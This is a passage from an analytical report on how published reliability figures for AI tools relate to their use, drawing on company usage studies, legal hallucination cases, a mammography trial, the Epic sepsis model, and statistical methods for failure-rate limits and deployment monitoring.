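Some evidence suggests that better models do not fully explain why the longest Claude Code turns grew longer. Their length rose smoothly through several model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected sharp jumps if capability alone were responsible. The smooth growth is also mild evidence against a large, immediate effect from the scores published at each launch. But the measure covers only one turn in a thousand, and published scores could affect use slowly, for instance by persuading a company to buy the product months later.

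Product changes can also have large effects on usage. During the Codex study, OpenAI launched Mac and Windows apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan. Inside OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting generated about 20% of their AI-written text in Codex in early April 2026 and about 75% a month later. The company was running training sessions and encouraging staff to adopt Codex at the time, which probably contributed a lot to the increase.

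Users have not always supervised models less as the models improved. The share of Claude chat conversations in which users handed over a task with minimal discussion rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to collaborate more, but it had also changed the model that classified the conversations, which can alter the results. Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling again in the June edition of the Index and added a new classifier, so comparisons across editions need care.

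Published figures probably matter least to the heaviest users of these systems. Someone who has completed 750 sessions has a lot of direct evidence of how reliable a system is, and in Yin and colleagues' experiments a few minutes of experience weakened the effect of a stated accuracy. A new user or a manager choosing a product has less such evidence. The company studies did not record what figures either group had seen.

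In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, a published result changed what people believed about their own work. The survey did not test whether they also used AI differently.

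Studies of how people use AI could change that use. In its autonomy study, Anthropic concludes that models can handle considerably more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of software tasks that take people nearly five hours with its own finding that Claude Code's very longest turns typically last about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the first measures how long a person would need and the second measures how long Claude runs. A manager who remembers only the conclusion could decide that staff are checking the AI's work too much.

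The companies could measure the effect of a figure by running a version of the experiment suggested earlier on their own new users. They would show a true success rate to a random half and follow everyone for several months. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups, including METR, design their own studies of its usage data. Each group analysed roughly 250,000 existing conversations, but none varied what users were told.

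## Case reports from legal research and medicine

Company usage records cover huge numbers of tasks, but they rarely show what users had heard about a system or how its errors affected them. Court judgments and hospital studies cover fewer cases in more detail. A few let readers compare a vendor's claims with independent tests and with what happened when people used the product.

### Legal research tools and "hallucination-free" citations

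Language models sometimes invent court cases, and US judges have been punishing lawyers for citing these invented cases since 2023. Legal database companies offered a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database for relevant documents and a language model answers from them. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" when it launched Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival Westlaw database, said in February 2024 that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

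In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three of these tools more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions beforehand, so they could not select ones the tools got wrong, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as supporting a statement. They counted refusals and answers without proper sources as incomplete.

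| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. But their hallucination rates were far from "nearly zero", and Magesh and colleagues concluded that the companies had overstated their claims.

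LexisNexis had promised only "hallucination-free citations", though, which is narrower than promising accurate answers. An answer can link to a real case and still misdescribe it. Westlaw's tool, for example, gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual decision in a case about repaying fraudulent loans. Dahn (2024), who runs Westlaw's product management, complained in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people often use "hallucination" to mean only fabrication, which is just one type of error. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the advertising. A lawyer who took "hallucination-free citations" to mean that the answers needed no checking would have been wrong even if every cited case existed.

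Thomson Reuters disputed the results. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company said its own tests showed that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". In principle, the gap between this figure and the study's 42% could arise because customers ask a different mix of questions. For example, the tool would be 90% accurate overall if about 17% of customers' questions were like the study's and it correctly answered 42% of those and all of the others.

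That is hard to believe, because the tools did best on questions containing a false premise and worse on the types closest to lawyers' ordinary work. The two sides may also have graded answers differently. An outsider cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the grading without seeing the company's questions and grading rules.

The company's objection about its other product is stronger. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* explains that Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of practice guides and that the company designed it to decline other questions. That could account for many of the incomplete answers, but not for the 17% of answers that contained false information. LexisNexis used the study in its marketing. In the headline of *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), it put Lexis+ AI's rate of accurate answers at "more than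 three times" that of a Thomson Reuters product, which was Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI's rate was about 1.5 times that of Westlaw's research tool.

### Old error rates for changed products

LexisNexis soon added newer language models to Lexis+ AI, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and improved the retrieval step, according to Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis announces new capabilities for Lexis+ AI including RAG enhancements*. The company's wording also became more cautious. By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was listing ways Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination, and LexisNexis' *Fact-checking AI* shows users how to open and check each cited source. Thomson Reuters launched a new version of its CoCounsel assistant in August 2025.

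The 2024 error rates are still cited, although the products they described are out of date. *Verify, Guide, Train* (2026), an article by the large law firm White & Case, states in the present tense that legal research tools hallucinate "between 17% and 33% of the time". It quotes a 2025 ruling by a Florida appeals court that does the same. If the current tools are better, these statements exaggerate the danger, but they may still do some good by making lawyers check more. An outdated figure that is too favourable would make them check less.

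At these error rates, a modest drop in checking makes a brief much more likely to contain a false statement. Suppose a brief relies on ten answers, each with an independent 17% chance of containing a false statement. If nobody checks them, the brief has an 84% chance of containing at least one. A lawyer who catches 95% of the false statements reduces that chance to 8%, but one who catches 80% reduces it only to 29%.

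### Lawyers who relied on the tools

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, became suspicious of a brief partly because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". A member of the lawyer's staff had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and the lawyer had spent six hours adding to it. The brief cited real authorities but contained three quotations that did not appear in them. It also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it.

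These errors resemble the ones Magesh and colleagues found. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed every error, so a promise of genuine citations could lead lawyers to check the wrong thing. The Sixth Circuit cited the 2024 study in warning that lawyers must understand a tool's weaknesses even when a trusted company provides it. It removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. The lawyer admitted to being unfamiliar with CoCounsel, but the opinion does not mention any reliance on the company's accuracy claims.

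In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.com Inc* (2026), Judge Kearney dealt with a motion containing at least eight defective citations. The supervising lawyer swore that a new law clerk had used Lexis+ AI and another LexisNexis product, Protégé, as the main research tools. Kearney did not determine which tool had produced the errors.

Three people could have caught the citation errors. The supervising lawyer asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations, then signed the motion without checking them, and a second lawyer signed it without reading the cases. If three people each independently caught 80% of errors, all three would miss fewer than 1%. But each lawyer relied on someone else to have checked, so their signatures added almost no protection.

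Other cases are even harder to trace to one product. Above the Law's *Law Firms Use Artificial Intelligence To Earn Very Real $31K Sanction* (2025) describes an insurance case from that year in which nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The lawyer who had prepared the outline named CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini as sources, according to the ABA Journal, so any of the three could have been responsible.

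### Why the lawyers trusted the tools

A South African case comes closer to linking a vendor's claim to how its tool was used. In *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator*, Smit (2025) noticed that two cases cited by one side did not exist. The lawyer who had added them explained that the research tool, Legal Genius, was advertised as "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation", a claim that gave no error rate. The lawyer, who had an obvious reason to blame the advertising, also blamed time pressure and had earlier told the court that somebody had filed the wrong version of the document.

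Lawyers can also trust a tool because of a claim that nobody made about it. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that a lawyer whose filings cited seven non-existent cases had used a tool called Irys, wrongly believing that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations. The lawyer had in effect extended Westlaw's reputation to an unrelated product, much as participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their beliefs from one task to the next.

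Court records show how checking failed in particular cases, but not how often it fails. CalMatters reports that a database of AI hallucinations in legal cases around the world had reached 1,922 entries, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 US federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. Many lawyers now use AI, and these counts leave out the invented quotations they find and delete before filing, as well as errors that neither the judge nor the opposing side notices.

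### What the Swedish mammography trial covers

A randomised trial records successes as well as failures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the system assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

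Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The trial showed that AI support was not appreciably worse by this measure, but a difference of 11 women is too small to show that it was better.

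The 80.5% figure is for radiologists and software working together. It applies most directly to a screening programme that serves similar women and uses the same version of the software for the same task. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, so a hospital that installs a later version needs evidence that it performs at least as well.

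The figure would not apply to a programme that let the software clear scans without a radiologist, or to one that dropped the second reader for every scan. It also would not apply if radiologists, after years of seeing low-risk scores, looked at scans less carefully than they did in the trial. A clinic could not apply it to women with symptoms either, who are more likely to have cancer and may have different kinds.

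The share of positive results that are correct can change in a different population even if the accuracy rates stay the same. In the AI group, the published rates imply that about 30% of women with a positive screening result had cancer. If a programme extended the same screening to younger women with half the cancer rate, only about 18% of positive results would be correct.

Some descriptions of the trial already go beyond what it tested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the researchers' view that the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where health workers are scarce. A summary for doctors by epocrates suggests that "AI-enabled single reading" may be a viable alternative to double reading, although the trial kept two readers for some scans. A short-staffed clinic could take that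 as support for having one radiologist read every scan.

The summary does not show that any clinic has done so. Any effects would also take time to appear, because Sweden invites most women for screening only every 1.5 to 2 years. A programme that changed how it reads mammograms after the trial's publication in January 2026 would not yet know how many interval cancers had followed.

### The Epic sepsis model

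Hospitals widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had established how well it worked. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

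Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, a 2021 study led by Andrew Wong, was one of several that found that the original model separated the two groups poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the AUROC range in outside studies as 0.47 to 0.83.

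Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons why outside results differed from Epic's own validation. One is that the original model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model can get credit for a warning that comes too late to be useful.

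Epic released a replacement in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. The company told Wong and colleagues that the new model had scored between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. The researchers tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the original ran silently in the background. The new model did better at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

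| Health system | AUROC of new model | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Patients with alerts who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 39% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 72% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60% | 35 | 20% |

The model did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think it is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop during a hospital stay, which are more complex. If so, a hospital's mix of patients affects the model's accuracy, much as the mix of easy and hard tasks does in the made-up example. Alert settings also do not transfer well between hospitals. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught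 fewer at Emory's threshold of 37.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so these results do not cover a hospital that installs it unadjusted. Epic's range was fairly accurate for the new model, but a hospital deciding whether to install it would still have needed to test it locally.

The case suggests that bad figures can be slow to discourage use. In August 2025, four years after Wong's first study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. They may not have known about the results, or may have put off the work of switching. The case provides little evidence about whether good figures encouraged hospitals to adopt either model.

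### Predictions that change treatment

Sepsis alerts can also raise their own measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if there were signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered both a test for infection and repeated doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these for a patient who would not otherwise have received them, the patient can be counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct. Suppose 15 of 100 alerts would have been correct anyway, and the alerts lead doctors to order the test and antibiotics for five more patients, whose organ failure has another cause. The share of alerts counted as correct rises from 15% to 20%, although the model has not detected any more sepsis.

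Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They think any effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level and the hospitals already had alerts from the original model. But if those earlier alerts had also inflated the historical rate, comparing the two periods would not reveal it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about a more serious problem, in which acting on an accurate prediction makes patients worse off. Suppose a model predicts survival for 1,000 seriously ill patients. It gives half of them a 30% chance and the other half an 80% chance, and both forecasts are correct under the usual treatment. Doctors then stop giving intensive treatment to the first group because it seems futile, and survival in that group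 falls to 10%.

A hundred more people die, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.85, because the patients it ranked as less likely to survive now die more often. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model had improved. Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 30% survival and only 10% survived. But if the developer then retrained the model on the new records, it would correctly predict 10%. The new forecast would be self-fulfilling, and it would give doctors an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

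In this example, the usage mix stays the same, with the same types of patients in the same proportions, but their survival changes. The surgeon report cards, by contrast, changed which patients had operations. Reporting survival separately for each type of patient would not correct the forecasts here, because the treatment has changed the survival rate within each type.

A prediction can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a sepsis alert leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. A model whose alerts help doctors prevent many cases could then look less accurate than one that doctors ignore. If forecasts match outcomes equally well before and after a hospital starts using them, and the patients are similar in both periods, then the average outcome for patients with any given forecast has not changed, so acting on the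 forecasts has not helped those patients on average.

Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a clinical model helps. Wong and colleagues did not try to measure whether the new sepsis model reduced deaths. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar patients treated with and without the alerts, as the Swedish trial did for screening.

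## Statistical methods for figures that survive a change in use

A publisher can choose reliability figures that stay correct over a range of uses. The simplest way is to measure the failure rate separately in each context, publish those rates and let readers weight them by how often they use the system in each context.

### Separate rates and a stated mix

The made-up system fails on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, so a reader who expects 20% of tasks to be hard can calculate an overall failure rate of 2.8%. A reader who knows only that the hard share will be at most 40% can set an upper limit of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%. This limit does not depend on why the mix changes, so it also covers changes that the published figure causes. Under the weak response described earlier, the limit holds because the hard share never exceeds 40%, whatever the publisher announces. Under the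 strong response, the hard share reaches 45% and the failure rate rises to 5.05%, which is above the limit.

With more contexts, the reader finds the upper limit on the overall failure rate by giving the worst context its largest possible share of use, then the next worst, and so on. Suppose three kinds of task have failure rates of 10%, 4% and 1%, and the first two will make up at most 20% and 30% of use. The limit is 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.5 × 1%, or 3.7%.

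To compare systems, a publisher can apply each one's per-context failure rates to the same stated mix of tasks, which statisticians call standardisation. Suppose a rival system fails on 0.8% of routine tasks and 8% of hard ones, but 40% of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 3.68%, compared with 1.45% for the first system, although the rival is better at both kinds of task. If hard tasks made up 20% of each system's work, the rival's rate would be 2.24% and the first system's 2.8%.

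To adjust for differences in patients' risk, statisticians often calculate how many deaths a hospital would have had if each type of patient had died at the average rate, then compare that number with the actual deaths. This takes less data on each type of patient than estimating the hospital's own death rate for each type, but it can account only for recorded differences between patients.

Developers often have plenty of test results, but from a different mix of tasks than they expect in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to reuse these results by comparing each class's share of the tests with its expected share of use, then re-weighting. The re-weighted figure can be much less precise than one from the same number of tests drawn from the new mix. If only 50 of 1,000 tests were hard, re-weighting them to a mix with 40% hard tasks gives a standard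 error of about 1.7 percentage points. About 150 tests drawn from the new mix would give the same precision.

Per-context rates can also change if the contexts are too broad. Suppose the made-up system's hard tasks are of two kinds, with failure rates of 5% and 20%, and the easier kind is twice as common. Their average failure rate is 10%. If users then bring equal numbers of each kind, the average rises to 12.5%. The overall rate when hard tasks make up 40% of use is then 5.6%, above the supposed limit of 4.6%.

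### OpenAI's success rates for research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed 46% of them. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

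A team that gave agents only these last two kinds of work, in equal amounts, could expect a success rate of 52%. If coding made up 80% of the work, the rate would be about 36%. These estimates assume that the team's tasks resemble OpenAI's.

The 46% figure is less useful to someone with longer tasks. Suppose 30% of a team's tasks would take a person more than four hours, the rest would take two to four, and the team has no success rate for the longer ones. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. If agents do no better on longer tasks, the upper limit falls to 46%, but the lower limit stays at 32%.

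OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% covers only tasks they were willing to give to an agent. The rate could change if they became more or less selective, even among tasks in the two-to-four-hour band.

### Why a stated mix does not protect against weaker checking

Standardisation allows for a change in the mix of tasks but not for a change in supervision. Suppose users of the made-up system catch 80% of its failures, and the publisher counts only the rest. The published rates are then 0.2% for routine tasks and 2% for hard ones, and a reader with at most 40% hard tasks would calculate an upper limit of 0.92%. If users start catching only half of failures, the rate of uncaught failures with 40% hard tasks is 2.3%.

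Counting failures before anyone checks the output avoids this problem. The limit of 4.6% then also holds for uncaught failures, since in the worst case nobody catches any. But a firm with good reviewers may have a far lower rate of uncaught failures. It can calculate a tighter limit if it measures what share of errors its reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors in the output they review, and repeats the measurement as their habits change.

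### The rule of three

If a system has never failed in some context, the observed failure rate is zero, which is probably too optimistic. A standard remedy is to ask how high the true rate could be without making the clean record very unlikely. If a system fails with probability *q* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

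Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. For 300 trials, that is about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes tests of the emergency shutdown computer system for the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. Engineers put the system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000. If 5,000 independent tests produce no failures, the 99% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.092%, just below the claimed maximum of 0.1%.

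The calculation requires testers to recognise every failure. Failures are fairly easy to recognise in a reactor, which should shut down in every simulated emergency, but much harder to recognise in an AI system's legal advice. If graders notice only half of the wrong answers, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The trials must also be independent. If a developer tests a chatbot with ten rewordings of each of 30 questions, and the chatbot always handles rewordings of the same question alike, the 300 clean results count as only 30 trials, so the limit is about 10%, not 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can conclude without being sure of independence. Unless the assessor thinks the software might be completely free of faults, a growing run of clean tests can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence, possibly because a very long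 clean run suggests that the tests were too alike.

The rule of three limits the failure rate only for the kinds of task that were tested. After 10,000 routine tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the routine failure rate is 0.03%. If 1% of use then moves to a new kind of task, the limit on the overall rate rises to about 1.03%, because the system could fail on every new task. Another million routine tests without a failure would lower that limit only to about 1%.

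### A limit for a changed usage mix

Bishop and Povyakalo extended this reasoning to systems whose use no longer matches their tests. They assume testers have divided use into separate classes and seen no failures in any of them. Their method considers every combination of failure rates that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures, and finds the one with the highest overall failure rate under the new mix of classes.

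The rule of three in effect allows about three expected failures across all the tests. The worst case usually puts all three in the class where they would matter most. If class *i* had $n_i$ tests and will make up a share $p_i$ of use, the limit is approximately

$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

In their example, testers run 3,000 tests across five classes without a failure, but only six of the tests are in the rarest class. If use matches the tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If ten percentage points of use shift from the most common class to the rarest, the limit rises to 5.1% by the approximate formula, or 4.0% by an exact calculation. The actual failure rate may not have risen, but six clean tests cannot rule out a rate of 39% in a class that now makes up a tenth of use. A developer with 3,000 clean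 agent runs, only six of which involved live payments, would have the same problem if customers started using the agent for payments.

A few well-chosen extra tests help a lot. If any one class's share of use rises by ten points, adding 300 clean tests in the rarest class, a 10% increase in the total, reduces the worst limit from 4.0% to a little over 0.2%. Adding 300 in every class keeps it at 0.1%. If testers know only that no class will exceed 40% of use, they need about 1,200 clean tests in each class for the same 0.1% limit.

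Bishop and Povyakalo checked the formula against exact numerical solutions but did not test it on systems in use. It needs only the number of tests and the share of use in each class, whereas Bishop's 2002 method needed an estimate of how many faults remained in the program. Bishop and Povyakalo also found that an earlier formula by Ehrenberger would have given a limit of 0.2% in the example with the changed mix, about a twentieth of the correct limit.

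The method has two main weaknesses for AI. It requires a record with no failures, so it suits rare, serious events, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, better than ordinary wrong answers. It also covers only the classes testers have listed. If users find a new kind of work and it is recorded in the usage log under an old heading, the limit will be too low.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recalculates the risk as monitoring shows changes in use, then selects further tests to reduce it. It estimates the failure probability in a class with *t* clean tests as 1/(*t* + 2). This estimate is an average over plausible rates, not a 95% limit. In the five-class example, the shift in use would raise the overall estimate from about 0.16% to 1.4%. Another 92 clean tests in the rarest class would lower it to about 0.23%.

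### Expanding use after safe operation

Some systems need to be so safe that no practical amount of testing can show they are safe enough before they enter use. Developers often start with limited use and expand it if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how much expansion a record without mishaps justifies, by calculating the chance that the system will have no mishap over a set amount of future operation.

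Their calculation starts with a judgement, made before the system enters service, of the probability that it has no dangerous faults at all. If *f(q)* describes the assessor's initial beliefs about the failure probability *q*, the chance of getting through *F* more uses without a mishap, after *P* uses without one, is

$$\frac{\int (1-q)^{P+F} f(q)\,dq}{\int (1-q)^{P} f(q)\,dq}$$

The assessor only has to specify the probability that *q* is zero. For the rest of *f*, the method uses the values that give the lowest chance of future safety. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause a mishap soon.

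If the initial probability of no faults is 90%, the method gives at least a 94% chance that the system will complete five times as much operation as it already has without a mishap. The table shows the initial probability needed for different amounts of future operation. Its last column converts those amounts into calendar time for a fleet that adds vehicles at a constant rate.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Initial probability needed for 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Future time, as a multiple of time so far |
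|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% | 9.05 |

Rapid growth uses up the permitted operation sooner. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which a company runs five vehicles for two years without a mishap and then adds ten a month. With a permitted multiple of five, its record covers about the next ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, its record always covers at least the next 15.4 months. For an AI service whose total use has doubled every month, the same multiple would cover about 2.6 months, however long the record is.

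The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial judgement. An assessor who gives the system only a 50% chance of having no dangerous faults can extend operation by just a fifth at 95% confidence. Strigini (2025) uses a new type of airliner to show how much a small doubt matters. Suppose 90% of certified designs have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in every hundred. The risk on the first flight is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the design is bad.

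After 1,000 safe flights, a design that bad would almost certainly have crashed, so the risk on the next flight would be only about 1.5 in ten million. But if the bad designs crashed once in 1,000 flights, they would have a 37% chance of surviving that long, and the risk on the next flight would be about 400 in ten million. The method therefore considers the worst possible hidden fault instead of assuming one particular failure rate.

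Bishop and colleagues say the method suits early deployment, or simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines. A single mishap destroys the confidence, because it proves the system has a fault. A complex AI system is very unlikely to be faultless, so they suggest starting instead from the probability that its failure rate is below some very low level. The method then cannot predict a failure rate below that level, however long the system runs without a mishap, unless the assessor adds other evidence.

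It also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A year of safe routine work is therefore little evidence that the system is safe for hard work, even if the total amount of use stays within the limit. One solution is to count each kind of work separately, starting from zero for a new kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods for updates, which let assessors use evidence from before a change if they have good grounds to think the change made the system safer. That is a strong assumption for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

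### Estimating how readers will respond

The methods above allow for a range of possible changes in use. A publisher could instead try to predict the change by estimating the response function and publishing its fixed point, the figure that will still be correct after people respond to it.

The publisher could separate the response from other changes at the time by showing the figure to some customers this month and to others next month, and comparing the two groups over the same weeks. Choosing the groups at random would be better, because they would then differ only by chance. The publisher wouldn't have to lie to anyone, since rates for different stated mixes can all be true.

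Suppose one group sees the made-up system's measured rate of 1.45%, and another sees 2.5%, the rate for a mix with 17% hard tasks. Under the weak response, their failure rates become 3.95% and 3.48%. A straight line through these results has an intercept *a* of 4.6% and a slope *b* of −0.45, so the forecast fixed point is

$$p^* = \frac{a}{1-b} = \frac{4.6\%}{1.45} \approx 3.17\%$$

The publisher could announce 3.17% straight away, labelled as a forecast, instead of approaching it through repeated corrections. But the forecast lies outside the range of figures anyone has seen, so it relies on the response staying linear. Customers might also react to the description of the mix.

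Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that estimating such a response from samples adds its own error. With 10,000 independent tasks in each group, the 95% interval would be about −0.95 to 0.05 for the slope and about 2.7% to 3.6% for the fixed point. If the publisher already knows the two per-context rates accurately, counting hard tasks instead of failures narrows the fixed-point interval to about 3.1% to 3.3%, because hard tasks are much more common than failures and their share is easier to measure. Real experiments would need more data, because one customer's tasks tend to resemble each other.

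*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when ordinary records can reveal the effect of predictions about individuals. If a bank always gives the same risk score to applicants with the same features, its records can't in general separate the effect of the score from that of the features. They show that randomness in the predictions can solve this problem. Predictions that come in separate steps can also help if the outcome otherwise changes smoothly. For example, if a publisher gave AI systems letter grades, researchers could estimate a grade's effect by comparing two nearly identical systems on either side of a grade boundary.

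None of this works unless the bank records the predictions, and an AI developer would need to record which figure each customer saw. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that predictions change people's outcomes but not the mix of people, so their method suits a medical prediction that changes a patient's treatment better than a figure that attracts harder tasks.

Even when publication is randomised, people in the comparison group may read about the figure elsewhere. If half of them do and respond fully, the experiment will show only half the true effect. Assigning whole companies instead of individual users reduces this problem, but leaves fewer independent units to compare. An experiment lasting a few weeks would miss a gradual decline in users' checking over a year.

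### Alarms for a deployed system

If nobody can predict how use will change, monitoring can at least show when the failure rate has passed a limit. An operator who runs an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm just from checking so often. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that an operator can check after every result. It works as follows:

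1. From data collected before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's original failure rate.
2. Choose how large an increase to tolerate.
3. As results arrive, keep updating a lower confidence limit on the average failure rate since deployment. This limit must be valid at all times at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the original upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

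The test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, as long as the failure rate never rises by more than the tolerated amount. The operator can also set a fixed limit on the failure rate, such as 2% of tasks. The test is designed not to raise an alarm over changes in use that do little harm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data and altered images. In one simulation, the mix of cases shifted gradually, and the test consistently detected the harmful rise in errors. In another experiment, they gave a model trained on handwritten digits several kinds of altered image and set the test to tolerate a ten-point rise in errors. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised errors enough to trigger the alarm, although people would probably cope with that change most easily. None of these tests involved users who were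 responding to a published figure.

An increase takes much longer to detect when it puts the rate only slightly above the limit. Suppose the made-up system's rate rises to 3.95% as soon as monitoring begins. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, even an ideal test would need about 400 tasks on average to raise the alarm if the limit is 2%, and about 10,000 if it is 3.5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter when a change does more harm.

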